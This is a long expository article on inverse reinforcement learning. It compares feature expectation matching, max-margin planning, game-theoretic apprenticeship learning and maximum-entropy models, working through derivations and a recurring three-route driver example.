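# Maximum-entropy and gradient-based inverse reinforcement learning, compared with Bayesian methods

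## Reward weights and feature expectations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent pursues from a record of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes down a reward, a number that scores each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. The inverse problem matters because people can often show a behaviour more easily than they can write down the reward behind it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use driving as an example. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could put a number on each of these.

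Researchers call the observed agent the expert, though it may act imperfectly, and call a recorded sequence of its states and actions a demonstration. Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the situation, so they only have to find the weights. Feature matching, maximum-entropy methods and gradient methods that fit the expert's actions each return one vector of weights. Bayesian methods start from a prior belief about the reward and return a probability distribution over rewards.

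### From reward to behaviour and back

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of an agent that makes a series of choices in an uncertain world. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less. A reward n steps away is multiplied by γ^n, so with γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps away counts as about 0.35.

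A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value from a state s is the discounted reward that an agent can expect to collect by starting there and following π:

V^π(s) = E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ], with s_0 = s

The Q-value answers a slightly different question, namely what the agent can expect if it takes some particular action a first and follows π from then on:

Q^π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) V^π(s′)

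An optimal policy has the highest possible value from every state, and in each state it picks an action with the highest Q-value.

The inverse problem removes the reward from the list and adds demonstrations. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed it as finding the reward function that an agent is optimising, given measurements of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, its sensory inputs, and a model of its physical environment. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, recount that one of his motives was to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward transfers to new conditions better than a policy does. A small change in the environment, such as in the noise of its transitions, can make a copied policy useless, while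 the reward still applies.

The first algorithms came two years later from Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who began by characterising all the rewards under which a given policy is optimal. For a finite set of states the result is short enough to derive. Let the reward depend on the state alone, write it as a vector R with one entry per state, and relabel the actions so that the policy picks action 1 everywhere. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action 1, and P_a the matrix under some other action a. The value of a state is its own reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP₁V, and therefore V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The other half comes from the definition of an optimal policy, as Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, works through. The agent gets the same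 immediate reward whichever action it takes, so action 1 is a best choice exactly when it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those that action a leads to: P₁V ≥ P_aV, state by state. Substituting for V gives the condition

(P₁ − P_a)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, for every other action a

If R is zero, the left side is also zero, so the condition holds for any policy. An agent that receives no reward has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another, so zero reward is consistent with any expert's behaviour. A reward that is the same in every state satisfies the condition for the same reason. Any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies the condition also satisfies it. In the abstract of *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell call this problem degeneracy and treat it as a key issue in all the cases they consider.

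They chose among the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour by adding preferences of their own. Jordan Alexander, in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), describes two. The first favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best action by a wide margin, with a cap on the size of the rewards so that the margin cannot be widened just by scaling them up. The second penalises large rewards, which pushes most states' rewards to exactly zero. With these preferences, the search becomes a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. The preferences are sensible enough, but the researcher chose them. A driver's behaviour does not show that the driver's true reward is zero in most places, and a different tie-breaking rule would have returned a different reward from the same data.

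### Why the value of a policy is w·μ

With one unknown reward per state, the problem grows with the number of states. Features shrink it. A feature vector φ(s, a) lists k known numbers about a state and action, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit something, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

r(s, a) = w·φ(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + … + w_kφ_k(s, a)

The reward weights w are the only unknowns. With a separate feature for every state-action pair, the linear form can represent any reward, but there are then as many weights to learn as pairs. Abbeel and Ng also consider a true reward that is only approximately linear in the features. Their method's loss in performance is then at most proportional to the largest error in the linear approximation.

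Linearity has a useful consequence. Start from the definition of a policy's value, averaged over starting states:

E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ]

Replace the reward with the weighted sum of features:

E[ Σ_t γ^t w·φ(s_t, a_t) ]

The weights are the same at every step and on every run, so they come out of the sum and out of the expectation:

w · E[ Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t) ]

The remaining factor on the right is the vector of feature expectations, μ(π), which contains no reward term. Each entry is the discounted total of one feature that an agent can expect to accumulate when it follows π. The value of the policy is w·μ(π).

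So a policy's k feature expectations are enough to compute its value for any given w, however many states there are. Two policies with the same feature expectations have the same value under every w, including the unknown true w.

An observer can estimate μ for the expert without ever seeing a reward. Take m demonstrations, add up the discounted features along each, and average:

μ̂ = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_t γ^t φ(s_t, a_t), where i runs over the m demonstrations and s_t, a_t come from demonstration i

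Suppose γ = 0.9 and a demonstration shows a car in the right lane, then out of it, then back. These three steps contribute 1 + 0 + 0.81 = 1.81 to the right-lane feature.

Estimating feature expectations from demonstrations introduces two errors. The first arises because demonstrations end, while the discounted sum of features runs forever. For features between 0 and 1, Abbeel and Ng note that stopping after log(ε(1 − γ)) / log γ steps adds an error of at most ε, which means 688 steps at γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1. The second arises because m demonstrations are only a sample of what the expert might have done. Abbeel and Ng bound this error with Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of bounded quantities. Once each feature's total is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate for a given feature is off by more than τ is at most 2·exp(−2τ²m). This bound does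 not depend on the number of states, so a larger state space does not by itself require more demonstrations for this step.

### A driver with three routes

For example, a driver makes the same journey every day and chooses among three routes. Each route has two features, whether it is a motorway and whether it is scenic. One route, a back road, is neither. An observer records ten trips.

| Route | Features φ | Trips | Reward w·φ |
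|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | (1, 0) | 6 | w₁ |
| Scenic road | (0, 1) | 3 | w₂ |
| Back road | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |

Each trip is a single choice, so there is nothing to discount, and the driver's feature expectations are the average of the features over the ten trips:

μ̂ = [6·(1, 0) + 3·(0, 1) + 1·(0, 0)] / 10 = (0.6, 0.3)

The value of this behaviour is 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂ for any weights w₁ and w₂. The back road scores zero whatever the weights, so w₁ is how much better or worse the motorway is than the back road, and w₂ is the same comparison for the scenic road.

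If the driver's true long-run shares are 60% and 30%, a sample of ten trips would typically miss each by about 0.15. By Hoeffding's inequality, the observer would need about 220 trips to be 95% sure of having both within 0.1, though the bound is conservative and fewer would probably do. Treating (0.6, 0.3) as the expert's exact feature expectations simplifies the arithmetic, and the difficulty with the weights remains even without sampling error.

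Ng and Russell's approach looks for weights that make the driver's behaviour optimal. A driver who always takes a best route can vary only among routes that tie. This driver took all three routes, so all three must have the same reward. The back road has reward 0, so the other two must as well, which requires w = (0, 0). This degenerate solution is usually one of many, but here it is the only one. To learn anything informative from these ten trips, a method has to allow that the driver sometimes takes a route that is not the best.

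### Acting as well as the expert, and learning the expert's weights

The literature often conflates apprenticeship learning, which aims to produce behaviour that earns as much reward as the expert's, with finding the expert's weights. Ramachandran and Amir, whose 2007 paper gave inverse reinforcement learning a Bayesian form, distinguished the two. They noted that knowing the rewards is sometimes a goal in itself, as when an analyst wants to elicit a person's preferences, and sometimes only a step towards a policy.

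In the three-route example, a copyist can do exactly as well as the driver without learning anything about w. Taking the motorway with probability 0.6, the scenic road with 0.3 and the back road with 0.1 gives a value of 0.6w₁ + 0.3w₂, which equals the driver's under every w. This works while the routes stay the same, but if a new scenic motorway opens, with features (1, 1), the old probabilities don't show whether the driver would like it. Anyone who knew the weights could score it as w₁ + w₂.

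Abbeel and Ng guarantee that the learned policy performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's unknown reward, but they note that the algorithm need not recover that reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022) point out in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, in general, many different weight vectors lead to policies with the same feature expectations as the expert's.

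Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator shows how a learned policy can closely match a demonstrator's feature expectations while its reward weights barely reflect one of the demonstrator's preferences. One of them drove for two minutes in a "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first and preferred the right lane to the middle and the middle to the left. The driver's estimated feature expectation for the right lane was 0.598, and the learned policy's was 0.604. The weights behind that policy were 0.0318 for the right lane, 0.0078 for the middle and 0.0077 for the left. The policy therefore stays mostly in the right lane, but the weights for the middle and left lanes are almost equal, despite the driver's preference for the middle. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, which is true of the signs and the right lane, but they had no true reward to check the weights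 against.

The two goals call for different measures. Reward error is the distance between the inferred reward and the true one. Policy loss is the value lost, under the true reward, by acting on the inferred one. Suppose the driver's true weights were (1, 0.5), so that the motorway is best. An estimate of (2, 1) has a reward error of about 1.12 but still picks the motorway, so its policy loss is zero. An estimate of (0.7, 0.8) has a reward error of only 0.42 but picks the scenic road, for a policy loss of 0.5. Arora and Doshi prefer to compare values for this kind of reason. Rescaling a reward by a positive factor changes no optimal policy, while a small error in the weights can change behaviour a lot. Comparing values suits someone who wants a working policy. For someone who wants to know what the driver cares about, the second estimate ranks the two routes in the wrong order while the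 first gets only the scale wrong, a difference that neither measure quite expresses.

### One answer or a distribution

A method is called non-Bayesian here if it returns a point estimate, a single weight vector, as feature matching, maximum-entropy and gradient methods do. A full Bayesian method returns a posterior, the distribution over rewards that results from updating a prior on the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) similarly contrasts methods that pick one reward from the set compatible with the demonstrations with methods that average over a prior. Its first group includes a 2011 method that computes a MAP estimate, the reward at which a posterior is highest. That method uses Bayes's rule but still returns a single reward. The paper describes the choice of a single reward as arbitrary, which is slightly overstated for maximum entropy, since that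 method follows a stated principle. But a point estimate does leave out how confident anyone should be in it. If the driver had made 10,000 trips and split them 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000, the feature expectations would still be (0.6, 0.3), and a method that uses only those two numbers would return the same weights as it did after ten trips.

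## Matching the expert's feature expectations

Policies with equal feature expectations have equal value under any reward weights. Abbeel and Ng extend this to approximate matching, guaranteeing that a policy whose feature expectations are close to the expert's also has a value close to the expert's.

### Why a match is enough

Abbeel and Ng start from three premises:

- The true reward is a weighted sum of known features, r = w*·φ, with every feature between 0 and 1.
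- The sizes of the true weights w*, ignoring their signs, add up to at most 1.
- The learner has found a policy π whose feature expectations μ(π) lie within a distance ε of the expert's, μ_E. Distance here is ordinary straight-line distance, written ‖·‖.

The difference in value between the learner and the expert is then

|w*·μ(π) − w*·μ_E| = |w*·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w*‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε

The equality holds because the reward is linear. The next step follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which bounds a dot product by the product of the two vectors' lengths. The last step uses the other two premises, since a vector whose entries have absolute values summing to at most 1 also has length at most 1. So the learner's return under the true reward is within ε of the expert's, even though the learner doesn't know that reward.

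The bound on the weights only sets the scale of the reward. If the true weights were ten times larger, the gap in value could be ten times larger. *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012) also objects that the guarantee holds only if the learner scales the features as the true reward does.

### Where the premises can fail

Someone must choose the features before learning starts. Abbeel and Ng allow for a reward that is only roughly linear in the features, which covers a slightly wrong choice but helps little when a feature the expert cares about is missing. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a small example. Five cells stand in a row, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, and the learner's only feature is whether it is in the middle cell. The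 best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells, for a long-run average of 0.75 a step. Its mirror image moves left and alternates between the first two, for an average of −0.75. All starting cells are equally likely, so the two policies visit the middle cell equally often. A learner that matches the expert perfectly on this feature may therefore end up with the worst policy.

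Haug and colleagues measure this danger by the teaching risk, ρ, which is the length of the part of w* that lies in directions the learner cannot see. They scale w* to length 1, so ρ runs from 0 to 1. If the learner matches everything it can see, its value differs from the expert's by at most ρ times the distance between their full feature expectations. In the five-cell example ρ is 1, because the reward does not depend on the middle cell. Oddly, a worse demonstration can be safer. If the expert instead alternates between the third and fourth cells, the only other deterministic policy that looks the same to the learner alternates between the second and third, which loses much less value.

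*Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) learns the features too, on the grounds that nobody can generally ensure that a fixed set contains the expert's reward. The method matches expected features directly, without computing an explicit reward. This may suit someone who wants a policy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to learn what the expert values.

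The learner also has only an estimate of μ_E, averaged over m demonstrations. Abbeel and Ng show that the learned policy comes within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. The quantity ε(1 − γ) is the error as a fraction of the largest total that one feature can reach. With 64 features, an error of a tenth and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations. This is a sufficient number and, to judge by their experiments, far more than the method needs.

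A sample average can also be a point that no policy can reach. If an action succeeds 70% of the time and the expert happens to succeed in nine tries out of ten, no policy will average 0.9. Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, therefore aim for the achievable point closest to the estimate.

A more serious mismatch arises when the expert can do something the learner cannot. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog, describes a video game in which a human sometimes collects a star and the learner never manages to. Collecting stars distinguishes the human from every policy the learner has tried, so the weights may come to reward it above all else. The learner then pursues stars and may score very few points, even if it could have matched the human's score by other means. Abbeel and Ng exclude this case by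 assuming that the learner can find an optimal policy for any weights. Such a policy must do at least as well as the expert under those weights.

None of the premises requires the expert to perform well. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the learner's performance will be close to the expert's even when the expert performs badly. If the driver's true weights were (1, 0.5), always taking the motorway would earn a reward of 1 per trip. The driver's mixture of routes would earn only 0.75, as would a learner that matches the driver's feature expectations.

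### Searching for a match

Each policy's feature expectations are a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The learner can also reach points in between by mixing policies, which means drawing one at random before each run and following it to the end. The mixture's feature expectations are the weighted average of its component policies' feature expectations. The difficulty is the number of policies, since a 128-by-128 grid with four actions has 4^16,384 deterministic ones.

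Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method avoids listing them all. It starts from an arbitrary policy and repeats three steps:

1. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin t.
2. If t is at most ε, stop.
3. Otherwise, compute the best policy for the reward w·φ, work out its feature expectations, and add it to the list.

Step 1 is the quadratic program that a support vector machine solves to separate two classes of points, with the expert alone in one class and the listed policies in the other. When the method stops, no permitted weights separate the expert from the list by more than ε. A final quadratic program finds the mixture of listed policies whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E, and the distance between them is at most ε. The mixture needs at most k + 1 policies.

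A designer who dislikes mixtures can test the listed policies by hand and keep one. The mixture's value is an average of its components' values, so at least one component has a value at least as high as the mixture's under the true reward, but someone has to recognise it by inspection. In the three-route example, with true weights (1, 0.5), keeping only the motorway policy would even improve on the driver.

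The projection method replaces step 1 with simple arithmetic. It keeps track of a single point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets the weights to whatever is still missing:

w = μ_E − μ̄

It then computes the best policy for these weights, draws a line from μ̄ to that policy's feature expectations μ, and moves μ̄ to the point on the line closest to μ_E. If some policy can achieve μ_E, the best policy for w scores at least as high under w as the expert does. Therefore w·(μ − μ̄) ≥ w·(μ_E − μ̄) = ‖w‖², which is positive until μ̄ equals μ_E, so moving from μ̄ toward μ always reduces the distance to μ_E at first.

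Abbeel and Ng prove that both methods stop after at most

O( [k / ((1 − γ)²ε²)] · log[k / ((1 − γ)ε)] )

iterations. The proof shows that each iteration shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor for as long as it exceeds ε. That factor is very close to 1. With 64 features and a target of a tenth of one feature's largest total, the proof allows for about 56,000 iterations. Abbeel and Ng's own convergence plot, for a problem with 64 features, covers 30.

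Zahavy and colleagues later recognised the projection method as a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, published in 1956, which minimises a convex function over a region by solving a series of linear problems. Here the function is half the squared distance to μ_E, the region is the set of achievable feature expectations, and solving each linear problem means finding an optimal policy. Known results on Frank–Wolfe then remove the logarithm from Abbeel and Ng's bound. Zahavy and colleagues also show how to turn a mixture into a single stochastic policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, this policy takes each action in the same proportion as the mixture does.

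### The driver's weights never settle

The driver's feature expectations are (0.6, 0.3). Starting from the back road, whose features are (0, 0), the projection method runs as follows.

| Step | Weights w | Best route | Mixture's features after the step | Distance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.60, 0.30) | Motorway | (0.60, 0.00) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.00, 0.30) | Scenic road | (0.47, 0.22) | 0.15 |
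| 3 | (0.13, 0.08) | Motorway | (0.55, 0.19) | 0.12 |
| 4 | (0.05, 0.11) | Scenic road | (0.51, 0.24) | 0.10 |

The preferred route changes at each step. After step 1, the mixture matches the driver's share of motorway exactly but has no scenery, so the next weights reward only scenery. Step 2 adds the scenic road and reduces the shares of the other two routes, so the mixture again has too little motorway.

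Meanwhile, the behaviour improves steadily. After step 3, the mixture's reward is within 0.12 of the driver's under any weights of length at most 1. For example, with true weights of (0.5, 0.5), the driver's reward is 0.45 per trip and the mixture's is 0.37.

If the search went on forever, μ̄ would reach (0.6, 0.3) and the weights would shrink to zero. As with Ng and Russell's approach, only zero weights make the driver's mixture exactly optimal. The max-margin method reaches them faster. Once it has all three routes on its list, a mixture of them reproduces the driver exactly, so the widest margin is 0, attained with weights (0, 0).

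Progress in the table is slow because the mixture began as pure back road and each step reduces that share only a little. After step 2, the back road still makes up 31% of the mixture, against the driver's 10%. Zahavy and colleagues add "away steps", which directly reduce the weight of a policy that keeps the mixture far from the expert's feature expectations. At step 3, an away step would cut the back road's share to 11% and the remaining distance from 0.15 to about 0.015, compared with 0.12 for an ordinary step. With away steps, the number of iterations grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε², though the constant depends on the geometry of the problem. Zahavy and colleagues found that away steps had a clear advantage in a 5 by 5 grid and in a driving simulator.

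### Why the guarantee leaves out the weights

The weights are no more trustworthy when the driver is perfectly consistent. Suppose the driver always takes the motorway, so that μ_E is (1, 0). The projection method computes weights of (1, 0) if it starts from the back road and (1, −1) if it starts from the scenic road. In both cases it then finds the motorway and stops, having copied the driver perfectly. The starting policy determines whether scenery gets a zero or a negative weight, even though the true weights might be (1, 0.9).

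The inequality used to prove the guarantee does not involve the computed weights, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents the method as giving a guarantee only about the policy.

Matching feature expectations can also leave the learner's behaviour undetermined. With only three routes, just one set of shares gives (0.6, 0.3). If a scenic motorway with features (1, 1) opens, many sets of shares give the same result. The learner could keep the old shares, or take the scenic motorway 30% of the time, the plain motorway 30% and the back road 40%. Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) conclude in *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* that feature matching needs a further condition to pick out one policy, and the most popular choice is to maximise entropy.

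### The grid and the five driving styles

Abbeel and Ng tested the method on problems where they knew the true reward. They divided a grid of 128 by 128 cells into 64 square regions and used one feature per region. About one region in ten had a positive reward, drawn at random. Each move had a 30% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The expert followed an optimal policy.

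An experiment compared feature matching with three ways of copying the expert's actions directly. The first repeated the expert's action in any state where it had seen the expert, and acted at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region. One always took the expert's most common action there, and the other chose actions at random with the expert's frequencies. Feature matching approached the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. Repeating the expert's action state by state required far more, and the regional rules never caught up because the best action varies within a region. Feature matching needed even fewer demonstrations when it was told in advance which regions had rewards.

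These results are strong, but the reward was exactly linear in the features, so the most doubtful assumption was guaranteed to hold. Abbeel and Ng also scored their method by the best policy on its list, which a user could not identify without knowing the true reward.

In their driving simulator, the "nice" style was one of five that they demonstrated for two minutes each, on a three-lane road with slower traffic. The 15 features recorded the car's position (one of three lanes, or off the road on either side) and its distance from the nearest car in its lane. After 30 iterations Abbeel and Ng chose a policy by inspection. For the five styles, the results include these:

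| Style | Collisions, driver / learned | Weight on collisions | Weights on left, middle and right lanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid cars, prefer the right | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.077 | 0.008, 0.008, 0.032 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 / 0.133 | 0.234 | 0.009, 0.049, 0.058 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0.000 / 0.000 | −0.106 | −0.057, −0.039, 0.093 |
| Off-road on the right, returning to hit cars | 0.060 / 0.057 | 0.108 | −0.049, −0.067, 0.059 |
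| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 0.060 / 0.054 | 0.009 | −0.277, 0.813, −0.510 |

Abbeel and Ng report that the learned policies qualitatively reproduced every driving style, but the match was not always close. The nasty driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the learned policy spent only 32% there. Such a gap can occur when a designer picks one policy by eye instead of using the mixture of policies closest to the expert's feature expectations.

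The collision weights have the right sign in all four styles where the driver cared about collisions, and the weight is close to zero for the driver who ignored other cars. The lane weights are harder to trust. The middle-lane driver never used the left or right lane and had no preference between them, yet the right lane's weight is nearly twice as negative as the left's.

This happens because, in both versions, the weights are proportional to the gap between the expert's feature expectations and those of a mixture of earlier policies. The car is always in exactly one of the five positions, so the position shares add up to one for both the expert and the mixture, and the five position weights should add up to zero. For all five styles they do, to within rounding. The middle-lane driver's weights show that the earlier policies had spent nearly twice as much time in the right lane as in the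 left, but they give no evidence of how that driver would choose between the two.

### Maximum margin planning

*Maximum Margin Planning* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2006) addresses route planning for outdoor robots, where a person can easily draw a good path on a map but cannot easily say how much worse grass is than road. The training data consist of several maps, each with a demonstrated path. The aim is to find a single weight vector w with which an ordinary route planner reproduces all these paths and also plans well on new maps.

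Zero weights would make every path optimal, so Ratliff and colleagues require the demonstrated path to win by a margin. The margin depends on a loss L(y), which measures how far a path y strays from the demonstrated one, for example by counting the cells that y visits and the demonstration does not. A path that differs slightly has to lose by a little, and a very different path has to lose by a lot. Since no weights may satisfy every such requirement, the method penalises shortfalls. In its simplest form it minimises

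c(w) = (1/n) Σ_i { max_y [ w·f_i(y) + L_i(y) ] − w·f_i(y_i) } + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where y_i is the demonstrated path on map i, f_i(y) is the total of each feature along path y, and λ sets how strongly the method prefers small weights.

The objective c is convex but has kinks where the best path changes, so it lacks an ordinary gradient there. A subgradient, which is the slope of any line that touches the function from below, takes its place. To compute one, the method adds the loss to the reward and runs the planner on each map. Call the path that comes out y*_i. The extra loss makes bad paths look better than they are, so the demonstrated path has to beat inflated rivals. A subgradient is then

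g = (1/n) Σ_i [ f_i(y*_i) − f_i(y_i) ] + λw

and the method updates w to w − αg, with a small step size α. If the planner's path crosses more grass than the expert's, the step lowers the weight on grass. With a constant step size the weights quickly approach the minimum but may stop short of it, while steps that shrink in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the updates, reach it more slowly. Each update needs only a run of a fast planner, so the method can handle maps that are too large for a general quadratic-programming solver.

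Ratliff and colleagues trained the planner on one demonstrated path on a satellite image, and it learned to follow roads. Trained on a different path, it learned to hide among trees. Both behaviors carried over to a held-out part of the map. In a second test, on laser data from a helicopter, they compared the method with a classifier that predicted the expert's next move from local features. The classifier was right about 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the expert's poorly, presumably because small errors add up along a path. Planning with a cost map fitted to regions that a person had labelled as low-cost or high-cost also produced worse routes than their method.

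For the ten trips, with a loss of 1 for any route other than the one the driver took that day, the objective is minimised at w = (1, 0) for any λ up to 0.2. This answer is definite and ranks the motorway first, but it scores both the scenic road and the back road at zero, although the driver chose the scenic road three times as often. A planner using these weights would take the motorway every day. The loss sets the scale of the weights, and if λ is small enough, doubling the loss doubles them. Osa and colleagues observe that margin methods work well when one reward is clearly better than the alternatives, and that otherwise a distribution over behaviours may be preferable. The second case applies here because the driver's route varies from day to day.

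Ratliff and colleagues wanted to imitate the expert's behaviour. They did not claim to find the expert's real reward and were agnostic about whether one existed. They also suggested pulling the weights towards a prior guess instead of zero, which lets a designer's beliefs influence the answer, though the output is still a single weight vector.

### Beating the expert

Syed and Schapire kept Abbeel and Ng's setting but tried to remove the ceiling on the learner's performance. They assume that the designer knows the sign of each feature's weight, and has defined the features so that more of each is better. The weights are then non-negative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to add up to 1. The learner chooses a mixture of policies ψ, and an imaginary opponent replies with the permitted weights that make the learner look worst next to the expert:

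v* = max_ψ min_w [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

This is a zero-sum game. Its value v* is never negative, because for any fixed weights an optimal policy does at least as well as the expert. When v* is positive, the learner beats the expert by at least v* under every permitted reward, including the true one.

In the three-route example, the designer assumes that the driver likes both motorways and scenery. The best mixture then takes the motorway 65% of the time and the scenic road 35%. Its advantage over the driver is 0.05w₁ + 0.05w₂, which is 0.05 for any permitted weights. The improvement comes from dropping the back road, which has neither feature. If the driver actually dislikes scenery more than they like motorways, w₁ + w₂ is negative and the mixture does worse than the driver.

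Solving the game directly would require a table with a column for every policy. Syed and Schapire use multiplicative weights, a method from the theory of repeated games. The opponent starts with equal weights on all features. In each of T rounds the learner computes the best policy for the current weights and its feature expectations μ, and the opponent multiplies the weight on each feature i by β^G_i, where

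G_i = [ (1 − γ)(μ_i − μ_E,i) + 2 ] / 4 and β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T))

G_i lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for features on which the learner is further ahead of the expert. Since β is less than 1, the weights on those features shrink most, and after rescaling, the opponent puts more weight on the features on which the learner lags. The final answer gives each of the T policies an equal share. In the driver's case, choosing the motorway in a round raises the relative weight on scenery, and choosing the scenic road lowers it by nearly twice as much, so over many rounds the two routes are chosen in the proportions 65 to 35.

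The number of iterations grows with ln k, whereas Abbeel and Ng's bound grows with k ln k. For 1,000 features and the same target of a tenth, the bound is about 28,000 iterations, compared with 1.15 million for Abbeel and Ng's method. Each iteration of either method still requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem, which takes a lot of computation in large environments, according to *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016).

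Syed and Schapire compared the two methods in a driving simulator, with features that rewarded speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road.

| Demonstration | Driver's record | Projection method | Multiplicative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast driver | Fast, 1.1 collisions per second | Fast, 1.1 collisions | Fast, 0.5 collisions |
| Bad driver | Slow, 2.23 collisions and 8.0 off-road events per second | Same as the driver | Medium speed, none of either |
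| No driver | – | – | Medium speed, none of either |

The projection method copied the bad driver to two decimal places. The game-based method produced the same result with the bad driver as with no driver, so its good record there came from the signs the designer gave the features. Syed and Schapire acknowledge that the learner ignores the expert to some extent when v* is positive. They advise a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the method goes back to copying the expert.

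In this method, the opponent chooses the weights. For the three routes, the solution of the game is w = (0.5, 0.5), because any other weights would let the learner gain more by favouring one route. These weights don't reflect the fact that the driver took the motorway twice as often as the scenic road.

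## The maximum-entropy model of behaviour

With the scenic motorway on offer, many sets of shares match the driver's feature expectations of (0.6, 0.3). Columns A and B below are the two mixes described earlier, and column C is a third:

| Route | Features | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | (1, 0) | 60% | 30% | 42% |
| Scenic road | (0, 1) | 30% | 0% | 12% |
| Back road | (0, 0) | 10% | 40% | 28% |
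| Scenic motorway | (1, 1) | 0% | 30% | 18% |
| Entropy | | 0.90 | 1.09 | 1.28 |

Column A never uses the scenic motorway and column B never uses the scenic road, although the two feature averages give no reason to rule out either. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) objected that a distribution picked from such a set may make some paths more likely than others in ways that the features don't imply. They therefore chose the distribution with the highest entropy, which here is column C.

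The entropy of a distribution P over paths ζ (complete sequences of states and actions) is −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), with natural logarithms. It is zero when one path is certain and, for n possible paths, reaches its maximum of log n when all are equally likely. In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed that someone who knows only a few averages should adopt the highest-entropy distribution that matches them. Ziebart and colleagues applied this principle to distributions over whole paths.

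### Deriving the path probabilities

Assume for now that every action has a single certain outcome, and let f(ζ) be the total of each feature along path ζ. The problem is to

maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ), subject to Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) = μ̂ and Σ P(ζ) = 1

The usual method for such problems attaches a number, called a Lagrange multiplier, to each constraint. Call the multipliers on the features w, one per feature, and the multiplier on the last constraint λ:

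L = −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) + w·(Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) − μ̂) + λ(Σ P(ζ) − 1)

At the maximum, the derivative of L with respect to each P(ζ) is zero:

−log P(ζ) − 1 + w·f(ζ) + λ = 0

Solving for P(ζ) gives exp(w·f(ζ)) times exp(λ − 1). The second factor is the same for every path, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. So

P(ζ | w) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(w·f(ζ))

Z is the partition function, a sum over all paths. Since entropy is strictly concave and the constraints are linear, this distribution is the only maximum.

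When journeys have no time limit, Z sums over infinitely many paths. Ziebart and colleagues note that the sum converges if the horizon is finite or the rewards are discounted, but can diverge if paths end only on reaching a goal, even when every step has a negative reward. For example, suppose a junction has two loops, each returning to it with a total reward of −0.5. There are 2ⁿ ways to go round n times, each weighted by exp(−0.5n), so their combined weight is (2·exp(−0.5))ⁿ, or about 1.21ⁿ. This grows with n, so Z diverges.

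For the driver's original three routes, we can calculate the weights from the share of trips on each route. The back road has reward 0, so exp(w₁) is the ratio of motorway trips to back-road trips, which is 6, and exp(w₂) is the ratio of scenic-road trips to back-road trips, which is 3. This gives w = (1.79, 1.10) and Z = 10. These weights rank the scenic road above the back road, whereas the margin method scored them as equal. They also don't shrink to zero, unlike the projection method's weights.

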